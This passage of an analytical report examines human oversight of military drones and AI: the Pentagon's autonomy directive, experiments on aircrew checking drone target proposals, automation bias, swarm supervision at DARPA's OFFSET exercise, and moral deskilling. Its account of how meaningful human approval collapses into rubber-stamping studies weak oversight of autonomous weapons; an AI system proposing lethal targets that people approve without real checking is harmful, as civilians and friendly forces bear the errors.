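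Gu and colleagues cite an earlier study of robots in which a language model's explanations were clear but not consistently accurate. They planned an experiment that would plant errors in the agent's perception, decisions or actions and test whether people could identify them, but their paper has no results. Andrew Heier, who leads the ARCADE programme, says its tool is also affected by the false answers and bias that hold back public language models. His team has worked on both problems, but the laboratory's announcement gives no error rate.

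### When software also writes the debrief

Penney, who hosted the podcast, worries that pilots will lose a skill if software gives them a finished reconstruction, because working out what happened trains them to recognise the same pattern in the air. O'Mara replies that evidence should settle the matter. He has a good argument for the tools, because a day with a large practice fight can last more than 12 hours, and the crew is tired by the time it gets to the important lessons. Benitez adds that debriefs became quicker when his squadron could replay every cockpit screen, because instructors knew where to look.

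Those recordings showed pilots what had happened, but ARCADE also interprets it. Deciding whether a surprising action was smart or a malfunction is the skill that Search says is missing, and a pilot who asks the tool first gets no practice at it. Pilots could commit to their own explanation before they see the software's. The software would still save them time searching through data, but they would have to think about the surprise themselves.

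Errors in the debrief could also end up in the manual. If the tool wrongly explains a fault as a sensible shortcut and the Air Force uses that debrief to update its probabilities, the recorded fault rate would fall, and pilots would be more likely to tolerate the same fault on the next flight. Engineers could catch such errors by checking a sample of the tool's answers against the raw logs before reading its explanations.

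A correct lesson still takes time to reach the drone. Benitez imagines updates every three or six weeks, and until the next one arrives, a drone will repeat mistakes its pilots have already discussed. Each update also requires retraining the pilots. O'Mara used to travel between squadrons to explain new F-15 radar software, which came out at most once a year. Updates every three weeks would require about 17 rounds of retraining a year.

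## Approving targets that drones propose

Major Search would leave decisions about targets and weapons to people, and the US Air Force has set the same rule for its new drones. In practice, a drone flying ahead of a fighter will often detect a possible target first, and its software will prompt the pilot to approve an attack. The pilot makes the final decision, but may have only a few seconds and a small picture to base it on.

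### What the rules require

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That phrase does not mean that a person must approve every target. The Pentagon may field a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself if senior officials approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The directive waives this review for several kinds of weapon, including:

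- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones, again only against objects

Patriot's automatic mode fits the exemption for defending bases. The exemption for defending drones could let a drone shoot at an incoming missile unless the drone's pilot objects.

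A drone that waits for a pilot's approval would normally count as semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target, so it can skip the senior review. This makes sense if the pilot really chooses, but if the pilot approves whatever the drone proposes, the drone is in effect selecting the targets, and no senior official has had to consider whether it should. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the related argument that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

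The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that shows which actions the person must take and which the system will take. But its policy section sets no minimum time for a decision and no standard for how often the person must be right. A fixed minimum of, say, 30 seconds per decision would make it impossible to defend a base against a missile raid. But without any standard, an interface could meet every requirement and still leave the pilot no time to think.

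On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The memorandum aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It criticises rival countries for neglecting human oversight but does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which a person on the loop could do without approving anything beforehand.

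A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid update if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended in early September, but the Pentagon had not released the new version by late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that the bill does not explain what that would look like either.

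International rules do not settle whether people must review targets identified by AI before an attack. US and Russian diplomats removed a provision requiring this review from a draft United Nations framework, according to IANS, citing The Washington Post. The draft still states that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that countries meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

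French doctrine is firmer on this point. Researchers at the French Air and Space Force Academy cite lethal force as an example of a decision that doctrine keeps with people ethically, legally and operationally (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*). These differences could matter in a shared mission, where a pilot from one country may have to approve or reject a target proposed by another country's drone. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners have three policy wordings among them, and the window for authorisation is "measured in seconds".

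### What the pilot has to check

A drone might send a pilot a picture of an apparent missile launcher parked near a village and propose attacking it. The pilot has to judge whether the vehicle is a launcher, whether it belongs to the enemy and whether it is at the reported location. Checking the location can be hard because the drone's camera views the scene from its own direction, so a launcher reported as north of a bridge may appear at the bottom of the picture. The pilot, who is flying in a different direction, has to mentally rotate the scene to check this.

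Identifying the target is only part of the decision. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the law of war also requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. An enemy launcher is a lawful target, but the pilot still has to weigh the expected harm to civilians in the village against the military advantage of destroying the launcher. The picture may not show whether people are in the houses, how far the blast would reach, or whether the launcher threatens aircraft that will arrive in five minutes. As a precaution, the pilot could use a smaller weapon or wait until the launcher drives away from the village.

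Commanders can settle some of this before the flight. They can exclude an area around the village, restrict the weapons the drone may use or estimate the likely harm in advance. The pilot then mainly has to check that nothing important has changed. In air-to-air combat, the first job of the US drones, there are usually fewer civilians nearby, so the pilot's judgment is mostly about identifying the aircraft. A mistake could still kill a friendly crew or the passengers of an airliner.

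An "approve" button does not record what a pilot checked before pressing it. A pilot who checked the target's identity, the surroundings and the alternatives can press it at the same moment as one who checked only that the drone had requested approval.

### The French experiment

Hurault and colleagues tested the first part of the job, checking a drone's claim against a picture. Forty military aircrew, averaging about 24 years old, flew a simulated fighter in virtual-reality headsets for 15 minutes, using a stick and throttle to follow the terrain at low altitude.

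Every 90 seconds, ten times per flight, a sound and a yellow flash announced a proposal from a drone. The participant saw an image like the one from a fighter's targeting camera, with a target, a reference object and a short statement about where one was relative to the other. Half the statements were wrong, and the participant had up to ten seconds to judge each one correct or incorrect.

After the first flight, 18 of the aircrew trained for about 45 minutes at an ordinary computer, judging 160 more proposals without flying. After each answer, the computer showed them whether they had been right, along with a compass lined up with the image. The other 22 did no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

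| Group and flight | Wrong answers | Average response time (seconds) | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group, first flight | 48% | 7.5 | 14.0 |
| Trained group, second flight | 25% | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Untrained group, first flight | 51% | 7.9 | 14.4 |
| Untrained group, second flight | 43% | 7.1 | 13.2 |

In the first flight, both groups were about as accurate as a coin toss. Training cut the error rate roughly in half, and the trained group also answered faster, so its improvement did not come from taking more time. The untrained group improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

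Workload scores, measured with a shortened version of the NASA questionnaire, fell by similar amounts in both groups, probably because everyone was getting used to the simulator. The scores therefore did not distinguish the group that got a quarter of its answers wrong from the group that got 43 per cent wrong.

The participants' answers were close to worthless at the start, but time pressure in the fan-out sense does not explain this. Ten answers at seven or eight seconds each take up about 8 per cent of a 15-minute flight, far below the 70 per cent at which performance suffered in earlier studies. By that measure, the participants had plenty of capacity for more drones.

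### How far the result reaches

The study is good evidence that a short, inexpensive course can improve this particular skill. It also shows that military aircrew can start out very bad at a check that looks simple. Several features of the design limit what else it can support:

- The task was spatial. Nobody had to decide whether a target was lawful or how many people an attack might harm, and practice with a compass would not teach that.
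- The participants were young, and experienced pilots might have started from a better level.
- The comparison group did nothing while the others trained, so the study can't show which part of the training worked. The feedback may have mattered more than the repetition, and a ten-minute lesson on reading the picture might have done as well.
- The training used the same type of question as the test, and the test came one day later. The skill might fade within a month, or fail to carry over to a real camera image with cloud, smoke and moving vehicles.
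- The participants had to fly steadily while they answered, but the paper doesn't report how well they flew. Some of the trained group's improvement could have come from paying less attention to the flying.

The paper also does not compare how well aircrew did the task while flying and while not flying. They might have done badly at first because they were steering near the ground, or because mentally rotating a picture is hard for anyone without practice. A second crew member or software that flies the fighter would help with the first problem, and a compass on the picture would help with the second.

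Trained crews still got one answer in four wrong. Real attacks would probably hit the wrong target less often, because a pilot would have other information and a real drone would presumably be wrong far less than half the time. But the pace of the test was plausible. The Washington Post, according to IANS, reported that the US military used an AI chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That is about one every 90 seconds, the same interval as in the French test. A pilot in a single-seat fighter can't divide the checking among many people, as a headquarters can.

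### Guessing or automatic approval

An error rate near 50 per cent could mean that the aircrew were guessing or that they approved almost everything. When half the proposals are wrong, someone who always approves is wrong half the time. Hurault and colleagues report only total errors, so readers can't tell how often the crews accepted a wrong statement and how often they rejected a correct one.

Pilots who approve targets that drones propose can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. It is related to automation complacency, in which a person checks too little, but it can affect people who do check. A pilot may look carefully at the picture, see that a launcher seems to be on the wrong side of a bridge, and still decide that the drone must be right.

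Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects automation bias by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task and a decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the aid. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the pattern may not hold for pilots, but it is a reason to be careful with short courses. The French training taught aircrew to check statements, half of which were wrong. A course that mostly showed the drone being right could teach them to stop checking.

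There is little military evidence on this point. In the US Army's reliance experiment, busier aviators accepted more prompts, but the prompts were usually good advice. If pilots treat drones' proposals the same way, they are most likely to approve one quickly when they are busiest.

### When approval is a decision

Approval is a decision when the answer depends on the facts of the case. It is a formality when the pilot would have said yes anyway. A simple way to measure this is to compare how often the pilot approves good and bad proposals:

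Approval gap = share of good proposals approved − share of bad proposals approved

A pilot who approves everything has a gap of zero, because both shares are 100 per cent. A pilot who guesses also has a gap of zero, because both are about 50 per cent. A pilot who judges every target correctly has a gap of 100 points.

When a test contains equal numbers of good and bad proposals, the gap is 100 minus twice the percentage of errors, however the errors divide between the two kinds. For the French trainees it was about 4 points in the first flight and 50 in the second. The untrained group went from roughly zero to 14. In the first flight, then, the answers had almost nothing to do with whether the drone was right, whether the aircrew were guessing or approving everything. (The paper does not explain how it scored proposals that ran out of time. If it counted them as errors, the gaps among the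 answers actually given would be somewhat larger.)

Pilots with the same gap of 50 points can perform very differently. One might approve 75 per cent of good proposals and 25 per cent of bad ones, while another might approve 90 per cent of good ones and 40 per cent of bad ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, both pilots make errors a quarter of the time, but the second approves many more wrong targets. An air force would therefore need to publish the two shares separately.

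Total accuracy is even more misleading when the drone is usually right. In an invented example, a drone makes 2,000 proposals, 100 of them bad, and a trained pilot misjudges a quarter of the good ones and a quarter of the bad ones.

| | Bad targets approved | Good targets refused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot approves everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pilot checks each proposal | 25 | 475 | 500 |

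The pilot who checks prevents 75 wrong attacks but makes five times as many errors in total. A commander who looked only at accuracy or missed opportunities would conclude that checking was a waste of time and press pilots to approve. Whether preventing 75 wrong attacks is worth 475 lost opportunities depends on the targets. Most air forces would accept the lost opportunities if the wrong targets were friendly aircraft, but they might not if the wrong targets were empty trucks and the valid ones were missiles about to launch.

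The table also overstates how well a pilot who checks would do, because it assumes that pilots check equally well when bad proposals are rare. The 1993 complacency experiment and the Patriot shootdowns both suggest that they don't. A test in which half the proposals are wrong keeps people alert, so a more realistic version of the French experiment would make one proposal in 20 wrong and run for several hours. It would need many more participants or a much longer session, because a flight with ten proposals would often include no bad ones.

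### Measuring it in training

Simulators make the approval gap easy to measure, because the organisers know which proposals are bad. They could also vary the conditions to find out when the gap closes.

The most direct test for automation bias would show some crews the picture with the drone's recommendation and others the same picture without it. If crews accept a bad target more often when the drone recommends it, the recommendation is influencing them more than the evidence. The French study could not make this comparison because every picture came with a statement.

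Organisers could also speed up the proposals until the gap starts to shrink. The pace just before that point would be a better limit on a pilot's workload than a maximum number of drones, and it might be lower in a hard turn or during a fight. An eye tracker would help explain the result by showing whether the pilot looked at the target before answering. Response time alone is a weaker guide, because an approval within half a second is almost certainly a formality, but a slow one may only mean that the pilot was busy with something else.

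Bad proposals used in tests should also look believable. SKEMA Publika's *Drones and cyber*, a proposal for a simulation platform, argues for testing the whole chain from the sensor to the person's decision with plausible information that is inaccurate, late or contradictory. Late information is especially relevant to drones. A picture of a launcher may be accurate but a minute old, and the launcher may have moved next to a school since. A pilot can't catch that mistake by studying the picture more closely, but could if the display showed when the drone took it.

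The legal part of the judgment has no single right answer to score, but an instructor could assess it by questioning the pilot after the mission. For a sample of approvals, the instructor could ask what the pilot knew about nearby civilians, what alternatives there were and what would have changed the decision. A pilot who can't name anything that would have led to a refusal probably approved the target without making a real decision. People are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so the instructor should ask before showing the pilot how the attack turned out.

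A pilot also needs a practical way to refuse. If a refusal takes four screens and an approval takes one button, or if the drone repeats the same request every ten seconds until the pilot gives in, the design pushes the pilot towards approval. Organisers could measure how much longer a refusal takes than an approval, and count how many refusals pilots later reverse without new information. When a request expires, a drone that needs approval should hold its fire. If it attacks instead, the pilot has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and under the 2023 directive a drone with that mode would need senior review unless an exemption, such as the one for defence, covered it.

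## One soldier supervising a hundred robots

Soldiers on the ground are testing an alternative to having a pilot check each drone's proposals. One person gives a task to a group of small robots, and software divides up the work. DARPA tried this on a large scale in a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). Oregon State University put the resulting claim in the headline *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*.

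### The mock town

The final field exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, in a training town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. Two teams brought swarms. Raytheon BBN led one, with Oregon State University and the company SIFT, and Northrop Grumman led the other. The teams had to search the town, find a high-value target and secure it.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the person who commanded the Raytheon team's swarm. The swarm combined wheeled ground robots with quadcopters, which cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The team also added simulated robots, which looked the same to the commander as the real ones.

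Printed square codes around the town stood for enemies, bombs, civilians and medics. Robots read the codes with their cameras and looked up what each one meant. Some codes came with a radio device that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to stop its task until a medic revived it.

The codes made the exercise manageable, but they also removed the hardest part of a real attack, because a robot that read a code correctly could not mistake a civilian for an enemy. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system recognising real objects might make more errors and so add to the commander's workload.

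### Orders to groups

The commander stood in a cold concrete room, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset. It displayed a three-dimensional model of the town, with an icon for each robot, its battery level and its current task. The commander pointed at things with two hand controllers and could give orders in three ways:

- **A prepared plan.** The team wrote a plan before the mission and divided it into phases. The commander started each phase with a single signal.
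- **A group task.** The commander pointed at a building, for example, and chose "Surveil". A central program picked nearby robots with the right cameras, and each robot planned its own route.
- **A task for named robots.** The commander selected individual robots by hand, which gave more control but took longer.

The software also handled some problems that would otherwise have needed an order. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), a drone with a low battery requested a replacement and stayed on its task until it arrived, though people still had to change the batteries.

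### Estimating workload from a chest strap

Adams and colleagues used sensors as well as questions to measure the commander's workload throughout a shift. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, software trained on an earlier laboratory study estimated cognitive, physical, speech and auditory workload from the latest 30 seconds of data.

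The fifth component, visual workload, was missing because the researchers' eye tracker did not fit under the headset. They filled the gap with an average value from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. The overall score was:

Overall workload = 100 × (measured components + assumed components) / 70.4

The highest total in that model is 70.4, so the result runs from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, as in the delivery-drone study, and 25 or less as underload.

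The missing component matters because the commander's job was mostly visual, as the researchers say. Because the value for visual workload was fixed, the score could not rise when the commander searched the display for a lost robot, or fall when there was nothing to look at. The second limit may help explain why the researchers never recorded underload, even in a shift when a network failure left the commander with no robots to direct for more than half an hour.

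Other errors pushed the score up. The commanders' heart rates rose with stress, and the software partly counted this as physical effort, so it sometimes reported physical overload in a person who was barely moving. The noise meter often failed, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values around the typical level. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload. Those ratings averaged 33, compared with about 47 for the sensor-based score, though the two scales may not be directly comparable.

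### How often the commander had too much to do

The researchers collected 12,181 usable scores over 12 shifts, and 377 of them, about 3 per cent, were in the overload range, which amounts to roughly half an hour in all. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

Only two people served as commander in the study. Both had helped build the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. The table below lists each commander's shifts and the number of robots in the briefing before each mission.

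| Shift (November 2021) | Commander | Physical robots | Virtual robots | Scores in overload range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, four indoor shifts | Both, in turn | 0 | 17–93 | 3.9% |
| 12th | Second | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th | First | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14th | First | 93 | 80–118 | 0.5% |
| 16th | Second | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, midday | Second | 118 planned, later 81 | 30–125 | 6.1% |
| 17th, afternoon | First | 31 | 0 | 0% |
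| 18th, morning | Second | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18th, afternoon | Both together (first measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

The number of robots does not predict overload well. The second commander had more overload with 27 robots than the first had with 93. Over the whole exercise, the second commander's scores were in the overload range nearly three times as often as the first's. But the second commander also had the two most difficult shifts, and two people are too few to show how much of the gap came from the shifts rather than the commanders.

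The periods of overload coincided with operational problems. On the 16th, the team tried to get every robot out at once in front of visiting officials. The robots blocked each other and the commander had to work to free them. About 16 per cent of the scores in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. The longest period of overload came on the 17th, when the radio network kept failing and the commander's orders did not get through.

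### A hundred robots and one person

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but no shift they measured had one commander with 100 physical robots at work. The shift on the 16th came closest. Its commander sent out 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes and, after the team added virtual ones, a total of 103 different robots. At least 12 of the 103 must have been virtual, since the team had only 91 real ones, and the 103 did not all work at the same time. On the 17th, the team planned to use 118 physical robots but had to restart with 81. When it finally put 140 in the launch area, two commanders shared the work.

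The virtual robots added some work for the commander, because they needed orders and appeared on the same display. But they never broke down, blocked each other or fell out of the sky, as several of the team's older drones did in the strong wind on the 17th. Such problems took up most of the commander's attention.

The other OFFSET team has a stronger claim to having put one person in charge of a hundred robots. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, report that one Northrop Grumman operator controlled 174 physical robots at the same exercise, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They did not measure the operator's workload, and they say a proper user study should follow. The robots mostly searched the town, because the ground robots could not locate themselves accurately enough to enter buildings.

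The operator also had help from people left out of the 1-to-100 ratio. A swarm commander decided what to do next, a health engineer watched for faulty robots and network problems, and a field operations officer led eight or nine people who moved and repaired the machines. Taranta and colleagues write that each role carried as much responsibility as one person could handle without being overloaded. Raytheon's commander likewise relied on people who changed batteries, revived drones and watched for safety problems.

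Neither paper gives a score comparing a single operator's mission performance with a larger team's. Adams and colleagues say that their commanders completed their missions, which is encouraging, but a soldier who had not built the system might have been slower, made more mistakes or struggled more to recover from a failure.

### What the commander could not know

The icons on the display made the commander's information look more complete than it was. Robots lost contact when buildings blocked the signal from the radio station, and they had no contact indoors. Satellite navigation errors made their reported positions approximate. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the image was poor and the network was too slow.

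As a result, the commander often couldn't tell whether a returning drone had finished its task or had been disabled. One of the longer periods of overload, 3 minutes 35 seconds, came while the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries. The helicopter pilots had similar trouble keeping track of seven drones, but the commander sometimes didn't have the information at all.

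The first commander described a period when the robots' reports were at least half a minute old, but the team kept giving orders: "We were flying blind." In another case, the software could have assigned real drones to a task meant only for virtual ones while people were walking among the real ones. The commander had to pick out the virtual drones one at a time, knowing a mistake could be dangerous, and felt "red lined". Both commanders said selecting individual robots added to their workload. When they could not rely on the software to choose, they had little attention left for the overall mission.

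### Why group orders raise the limit

The fan-out formula applies when an operator instructs each machine separately, so one person can manage more robots by giving orders to groups. If each of the seven drones in the earlier patrol example were replaced by a group of 15 robots that coordinate among themselves, the same person could manage 105 robots, spending a little over one second on each on average.

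Taranta and colleagues explain this by how the operator's effort grows with the size of the swarm. If each robot needs its own order, twice as many robots take twice the effort. If the operator has to coordinate the robots by hand, as when two robots push opposite corners of a box, effort can grow faster than that. If one order covers the whole swarm, effort hardly grows. In one mission, the Northrop Grumman operator sent out every available robot using nine tactics and 14 shapes sketched on a map. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of the field, also cites experiments in which workload stayed about the same as swarms grew, when people controlled the group rather than individual robots.

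This works only while individual robots don't need help. As an invented example, suppose each of 100 robots needs the commander's attention for 30 seconds every two hours. Those 50 interruptions an hour take 25 minutes, or 42 per cent of the commander's time, before any group orders. If the robots need help twice as often, the share rises to 83 per cent, well above the 70 per cent ceiling. The limit on group control therefore depends on how often robots fail in ways that software can't fix, and failures were common at Fort Campbell.

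Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that there is no universal number of robots per person, because the number depends on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. They add that operators often still need access to single robots to diagnose faults.

In their own experiments, they tested the effect of changing the size of a swarm. In two online studies with 34 people in all, participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which vanished partway through. Participants then reported the missing drone's colour and rated their workload. When a swarm shrank slightly, workload tended to stay higher than it was for people who had been watching the smaller swarm all along. After a change of eight drones or more, that effect disappeared, but people became less accurate when the swarm grew.

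The effects were modest, the participants were members of the public, and real software could often spot a missing drone by itself. Still, swarms in combat will shrink as the enemy destroys drones, and a commander may not feel immediate relief when there are fewer to watch. The drop in accuracy also matters to a pilot who takes over a lost colleague's drones.

### Ukrainian crews

The numbers in Ukraine are much smaller. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, carried by To Vima as *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, on units that use software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. A senior Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had used it with up to eight.

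In a typical attack on a trench, one drone scouts and two carry small bombs. Three people run the mission:

- a planner
- a navigator
- a drone operator, who gives the drones an area to search and the command to attack

The scout drone maps a route for the other two, and the software then chooses which of them drops its bombs and when. The officer said the same mission would take nine people without the software.

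This is a large saving in crew for an army short of soldiers, but it still takes one person per drone. Even with eight drones, a crew of three would have fewer than three drones per person. The software replaces most of the pilots, but people still do the planning and navigation, much as a commander still chose the mission in OFFSET.

The account is unclear about the most important decision, the decision to attack. The operator gives "the command to engage when it is spotted", which could mean that a person sees the enemy position and then orders the attack. It could also mean that the operator chooses only the area and authorises an attack in advance on whatever the drones find there. Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, which fits both readings.

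According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which cites New Scientist, a Ukrainian manufacturer says that in a single test it sent ten of its quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The company says they killed two Russian soldiers. If the claim is true, people chose the area and the time, but no one looked at the targets.

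### Company claims and independent views

Swarmer's own figures are far larger than the officer's. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainians had used the software in more than 70,000 operations. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) gives more than 82,000 combat missions and describes software that lets one operator control dozens of drones. These totals don't measure how many drones flew together on each mission. Kupriienko told the Wall Street Journal that the company had tested the software with up to 25 drones, and he was preparing a test with more than 100.

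Independent analysts are more cautious. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that swarms "have not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields". It defines a swarm as a group of drones that is collectively intelligent and reacts autonomously to new situations. Three drones that coordinate which one strikes first barely meet that definition, so the company's figures and RUSI's view can both be right. Bob Tollast, a RUSI researcher, told the Wall Street Journal that "even a small level of autonomous teaming would be impressive".

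The officer's account is probably the best evidence available, since he uses the system and mentioned its faults. He said the drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. The software also makes each drone more expensive, which matters to an army that loses so many. But he is only one user, and other units may have had different results.

Swarmer's ambitions go well beyond a crew of three. Kryzhanivska's (2026) interview with the company in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* is headed "Our Goal Is to Replace All UAV Operators". She found clear progress in the technology, but nobody would predict when all operators would be replaced.

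### Sweden and Britain

In January 2025 Sweden's defence minister, Pål Jonson, announced a system that would let one soldier control up to 100 small drones, the ratio that OFFSET made famous, according to Jennings in *Sweden to field fast-tracked ‘swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*. The defence company Saab had developed it with the Swedish military in about a year. C4ISRNET's *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (2025) quotes Saab as saying that a single operator could assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone.

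The design follows the same principle as OFFSET. Aviation Week's *Saab unveils secret drone swarming capability* (2025) quotes Jonson as saying that the drones would "divide the tasks among themselves", and lists reconnaissance and relaying radio messages among those tasks. These suit a large group because a drone that searches the wrong street wastes time without killing anyone. The system is meant for soldiers who are not trained drone pilots, and Saab says people can learn to use it in days. Tom's Hardware's *Swedish Army's AI drone swarm tech* names the I 13 infantry regiment in Falun as the first unit due to receive it.

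All of these accounts predate the system's first planned test, in the Arctic Strike exercise in early 2025. They are evidence of what Sweden and Saab intended, and the figure of 100 is a claim about what the software allows. A trial would need to measure what a soldier with a few days' training notices when some of the drones fail, especially if that soldier is also walking, carrying a weapon and watching for the enemy, none of which OFFSET's commanders did.

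A British trial in Wales used far fewer drones but included a simulated attack. Eight quadcopters took off by themselves, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter killer drone*, which cites The Telegraph. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets representing a column of armoured vehicles. After a human operator gave permission, the swarm carried out a mock bombing.

The developers stress that only a person can press the button. But one press apparently released an attack on several vehicles, so the group order saves the operator time by combining several judgments into one. If seven vehicles in a column are tanks and the eighth is an ambulance, a single approval wrongly includes the ambulance. The operator could approve each vehicle separately, but that would take up to eight times as long and bring back much of the limit that group orders were meant to remove.

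## Whether managing machines keeps or erodes moral judgment

Philosophers and military officers disagree about whether people who manage machines gradually lose the ability to judge attacks, and much of the disagreement is about where that ability comes from. A pilot who approves an attack on eight vehicles with one press makes one decision instead of the eight involved in checking each vehicle. Over a career, such shortcuts could remove thousands of chances to practise.

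### Vallor's argument

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, set out a case for moral deskilling that later writers have defended, revised or rejected. She works in virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that concentrates on a person's character. Her argument has five steps:

1. Moral virtues such as honesty and compassion are habits. People acquire them by acting well again and again, at first by copying someone who already does.
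2. Every virtue depends on moral skill, the practical knowledge of what to do in a particular case. An honest person knows whom to tell the truth, when, and how much of it. Someone can have the skill and fail to use it, but nobody can be virtuous without it.
3. Soldiers learn to use force well by deciding whom to attack, when and how hard, and by having more experienced people correct them.
4. Automation hands those decisions to machines, so soldiers no longer get the practice.
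5. The skill then fades in those who had it and never forms in new recruits.

In her view, keeping a human on the loop does not solve the problem. Approving or vetoing a machine's decision takes a narrower set of skills than making the decision, and a supervisor may have a fraction of a second to do it, or dozens of machines to watch. Anyone fit to overrule a decision must also have made many decisions of the same kind, and nobody can gain that experience once machines make all of them.

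Vallor thinks the loss of moral skill would matter even if machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. People regret the disappearance of handicrafts although factories make equally useful objects, and she values moral skill far more than craft skill. Ideals of military virtue also separate soldiers from criminals and mercenaries, and make it easier for enemies to live together after a war. She considers the objection that soldiers already make snap judgments under terrible pressure. She replies that people can judge well in a hurry because they have practised, and that a chain of command in which nobody has practised is heading for disaster.

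She is cautious about whether this will happen. She writes that whether a technology causes deskilling is "an empirical question" that depends on how people use it. Computers, for example, freed many office workers from filing and copying and gave them harder work. She gives no data on soldiers. She suggests limiting automation to tasks that people consistently do very badly, and using artificial intelligence to point out morally important features of a battlefield or to give soldiers feedback on their decisions.

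In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2015) gave more weight to the possibility that new technology could lead to moral upskilling, meaning that people become better at moral judgment, but she did not think market and cultural forces were pushing that way. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* raises a similar doubt about work in general, because present conditions may break the usual pattern in which automation eventually opens new areas for human expertise.

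### The moral choices a mission manager makes

Vallor wrote mainly about weapons that choose their own targets. A mission manager keeps more of the decisions, so her argument applies to some parts of the job better than others. The frequencies below are estimates, not measurements.

| Choice | Example | How often it comes up | What the pilot learns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Whether a drone may follow an enemy over a town | Every flight, including training | Little, because a bad limit seldom causes harm on any one flight |
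| Accepting risk to civilians to spare a pilot | Attacking on a drone's picture instead of flying closer to check | Rarely, and only in war | Perhaps nothing, if nobody inspects the site |
| Spending a drone | Sending it to draw missiles away from a fighter | Often in a large war or a simulator | Quickly, whether the drone and the fighter survived |
| Overriding a drone | Turning back a drone that seems to be leaving its area | Often in early testing, less as software improves | Whether the override was right, if engineers replay the flight |
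| Approving a strike | Accepting a target the drone proposes | Never in peacetime, perhaps every few minutes in a major war | Whatever a later assessment finds |

Pilots can constantly practise setting limits for drones, provided that planners on the ground don't set most of them first. They can practise deciding when to sacrifice a drone almost as well in a simulator as in war, because only a machine is lost. Leaders of human wingmen never needed this skill in this form, so it is a good candidate for reskilling. The decision becomes a moral choice when other people suffer the consequences, for example if the wreck falls on a village or if a pilot saves a drone that could have protected a colleague.

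In peacetime, pilots rarely have to weigh risk to civilians against their own safety, so it does not become a habit. Drones could make the choice easier, since a drone can fly close to a target and look without endangering a crew. A pilot would then have less excuse for attacking when unsure of the target.

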